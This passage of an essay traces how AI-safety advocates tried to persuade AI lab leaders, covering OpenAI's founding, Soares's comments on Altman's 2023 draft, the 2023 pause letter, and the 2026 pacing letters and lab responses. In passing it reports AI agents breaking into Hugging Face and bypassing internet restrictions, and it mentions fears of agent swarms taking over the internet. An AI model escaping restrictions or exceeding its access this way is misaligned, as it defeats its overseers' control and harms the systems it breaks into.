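That May, Altman emailed Musk about getting ahead of Google and wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. Over dinner that summer, Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever discussed whether it was too late to start a laboratory that could compete with Google's. They announced OpenAI in December.

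Altman and Musk agreed privately that AI was dangerous, and then founded a new competitor to Google. The danger alone was not a reason to found a company. Altman also had to believe that nobody could prevent AI from being developed, and that he and Musk would handle it better than Google. If researchers convince an executive only that AI is dangerous, he has to decide for himself what to do about it, and executives usually decide to build something.

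Anthropic's origins are similar. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he came to think the risk depended heavily on the choices of the people building AI, so a careful company could make the whole industry safer by setting an example. He concedes that a company in the lead also speeds up the field.

This doesn't show that private persuasion made things worse. Altman was an ambitious investor who might have started an AI laboratory anyway, with less interest in safety. And if anyone ever privately persuaded someone not to found one, there may be no record of it. In 2021, several LessWrong readers still wanted someone to approach Musk privately, but he had already heard the warnings in private before he helped found OpenAI.

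### Comments on Altman's draft

In early 2023 Altman asked Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute to comment on a draft of "Planning for AGI and beyond". The post set out OpenAI's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Soares later published his comments beside the draft and final wording, leaving out some passages at Altman's request.

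| Subject | Altman's draft | Soares's comment | Published post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing weaker systems first | Would "avoid" having only one chance to get AI right | It wouldn't, and it sounded like an excuse to keep doing enjoyable work | Would "minimize" such situations |
| The purpose of AGI | "An amplifier of human will" | It should amplify the best parts of humanity | "An amplifier of humanity" |
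| What OpenAI would do if the risks grew | "Significantly change our plans" | Too vague | Change its plans "around continuous deployment" |
| Safety research | Often has to advance together with capabilities | Capabilities were far ahead, and a pause would leave years of safety work to do | Added that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress |
| Speed of the transition | Gradual is better than sudden | Releasing systems continuously wouldn't smooth out the sudden changes he expected | Unchanged |

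The sentence on safety research moved furthest towards Soares's position, though it did not commit OpenAI to a particular ratio. The promise to change plans became clearer but narrower. The draft wording could have covered training, but the published version covers only how OpenAI releases its systems.

Soares concluded that Altman had cut or reworded sentences to make them acceptable to people with a wider range of views, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his mind on the important disagreements. Soares may not have prompted even those edits, because Altman thanked about ten outside reviewers, including Helen Toner and Anthropic's Jack Clark. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model, less than three weeks after the post appeared.

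Soares partly blamed his own politeness. He had praised the passages he liked and stated his objections mildly, which might have made major disagreements look minor, so he added blunter versions of his comments for publication. He had first written "+1" beside a sentence about growing caution, and he added that OpenAI looked "on track to get everyone killed". He didn't expect this to change Altman's mind at once, but he thought the two were more likely to agree eventually if Altman knew exactly where they differed.

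The listener may therefore not realise how serious a polite complaint is, a risk that the worry about hardening leaves out. One reader was encouraged that Altman had asked for criticism at all, and wished that factory farmers would consult animal charities in the same way. Another found his calm frightening. Neither reaction shows whether a harsher private note would have worked better.

Soares also had no way to make Altman act. The facial-recognition auditors gave their targets private notice too, but the companies knew that publication would follow. Amodei describes another source of pressure, a private and polite message from recruits a company has lost. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more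 interested in the practice.

Amodei has an obvious interest in this story. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but points out that job candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. Competitors would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Even so, competitors would have changed because they feared losing staff, without anyone shaming them.

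### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked every AI laboratory to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and over 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023). The letter called on developers to use the pause to agree on safety rules that would make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't stop quickly.

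The letter also quoted OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond", which had said that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter said that point had come. It used a developer's own admission to press for action, as Control AI did later that year.

No major developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng argued against the letter in public. Amodei wrote three years later that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His objection deals with technical research,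 but the pause was also meant to give governments time to write rules, and they could have started on those while models were still weak.

The letter named no culprit, but others still criticised it. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers who study the harm AI already does complained that it gave too much attention to speculative risks. One online commenter expected the leading laboratories to refuse its request, and could imagine them "rushing harder" if they thought the law was coming. That would have been hardening, but there is no good evidence that it happened. Developers were already racing to build stronger models, and Altman's remark about GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI was in no particular hurry to start the next one.

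An appeal that names no company can still favour some over others, depending on where it sets the limit. Musk signed the letter, which called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, about two weeks after registering X.AI. His new company had no model yet, so it could train for months without passing that limit. Its first Grok model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4 by xAI's own account. The pause would have held back OpenAI and given Musk time to catch up.

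In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. None of them had agreed to the pause that an open letter called for ten weeks earlier. The statement was at least as alarming as the letter, but it contained no demands on their companies.

Campaigners continued to make stronger demands. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another letter, which called for a moratorium on superintelligence and had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

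### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to create the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

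The letter asked for the means to slow down later, not for any developer to slow down now, so people could sign it even if they thought the time to slow down had not come. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thought this distinction helped the letter win support, as did using the word "pacing" instead of "pause" and not spelling out the threat of extinction.

Soares called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He objected that it opened by saying a better future was possible but "not guaranteed", when experts were arguing over whether AI had a small or an overwhelming chance of destroying civilisation. He wrote that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge's safety would close it immediately.

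Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They were a small part of the industry. A count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, relayed by thezvi on the first evening, put the share of employees who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. Senior people were more likely to sign, and xAI was notably absent.

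The signatories included Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who had objected to critics' comparisons with Nazi officials. Despite the comparisons, he was evidently still willing to ask for something many of those critics wanted.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company is likely to agree with a request that it helped to write. When asked whether he would discuss "deceleration" with the White House, Altman said he wouldn't use that word, but that they had talked about "the need to pace it", according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

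### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

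Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

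Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though the details needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Altman was more willing than Amodei to act without new laws. He wrote the next day that companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

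Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A common limit adds little if each company can be trusted to hold back a dangerous model, but the letter's signatories, including Meta's chief scientist, had said that competition made this hard to do alone.

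Others distrusted those making the appeal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Although the appeal accused no company, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* described the plan as a way to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

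### From agreement to action

Musk's three words were not the kind of costly signal that Toner's paper recommended looking for. They set out no policy for xAI, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed. He also had a commercial reason to be friendly, since Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

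According to the same article, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because doing so would be "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. He may have given up very little with this apparent sacrifice, because OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a sale might come as early as 2027.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined OpenAI in signing the White House accord, which provided for outside evaluation. On 15 October Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to its systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six evaluators received office space, company hardware and internal tools. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customers' data. According to UA.News' *Anthropic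 grants METR employee-level access*, METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

That gives outsiders some power to embarrass Anthropic, which makes the promise harder to break. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. However, thezvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

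On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. He said no incident had prompted the training delay, and staff had used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is less than a quarter of the pause that the 2023 letter asked all developers to accept.

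Anthropic also promised not to use a newly trained frontier model for research on improving later models during its first 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Häggström (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the offer was hopelessly inadequate. He compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

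Häggström supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Over six generations the waits come to

6 × 14 = 84 days

under Anthropic's rule, and to between 360 and 540 days under the one Amodei wants from Congress. Even these totals may exaggerate the delay, since Anthropic can continue its research with the previous model while it waits. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and says that Anthropic may lengthen the period.

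It is too early for the results to show a slower pace. According to Reuters, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that each version of Claude directly accelerates the development of the next, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026). The company sold its shares to the public that month, so it was advertising its speed to investors while asking for a slowdown.

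OpenAI gave up more than Altman's endorsement required. It had already paused some training for about two weeks in August. In late September it said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI took these steps after its own systems misbehaved, and might have done so even if Amodei had never written his essay.

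Google continued to release models, bringing out four in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker. That doesn't contradict Hassabis, who had endorsed a direction but hadn't promised a delay. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, sounded more worried in November than Zuckerberg had in September. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unrestrained self-improvement by AI, and said that companies should start thinking about how to proceed carefully, according to Punto Informatico's article *Dario Amodei*.

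The rivalry continued despite agreement on pacing. Within ten weeks of Amodei's essay, Altman and Wang publicly criticised his willingness to hand decisions to AI. Amodei replied that some AI leaders repeated slogans about human control without changing their products.

### Comparing 2023 with 2026

Developers refused the 2023 letter and welcomed the 2026 appeals, but a gentler approach probably mattered less than other differences between the two. The 2023 letter wasn't a public shaming, since it accused no executive of bad character and made the same request of every laboratory.

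| | Pause letter, March 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Amodei's essay, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the appeal | A nonprofit outside the industry | Developers' employees | The head of a developer |
| Who was asked to act | All AI laboratories | The American government | Developers and governments |
| What they were asked to do | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Prepare ways to set the pace of AI development | Admit evaluators, then coordinate on standards and limits |
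| Cost to a leading developer of agreeing | High | Almost none | Moderate for evaluators, low for supporting later coordination |

Insiders wrote the 2026 appeals, and their colleagues could not easily dismiss them as ignorant of how AI works. That fits the research on criticism from outsiders, but it doesn't show that an outsider would have succeeded with the same polite wording.

AI had also changed since 2023, when the danger of uncontrolled agents was mostly a prediction. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Axios reported that Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Amodei said he changed his mind because of the same break-in and the speed of AI progress, and neither man said the tone of anyone's argument had influenced him.

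Harsh criticism continued throughout the three years between the letters. Protesters demonstrated outside laboratories, and campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence, with some calling developers evil. If gentle appeals get credit for the 2026 agreement, harsh criticism may deserve some too. Demands for a ban may have made pacing look moderate, as the radical flank effect would predict. But harsh criticism may equally have delayed the agreement, and the sequence of events is consistent with either explanation.

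Some of the agreement also came before the appeals that seemed to produce it. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks before Amodei's essay, and he had raised it with White House officials by July. So he may have already held the view he endorsed, just as a developer that refuses after public criticism may have decided to refuse before it. Much of the persuasion probably happened in unpublished conversations between colleagues.
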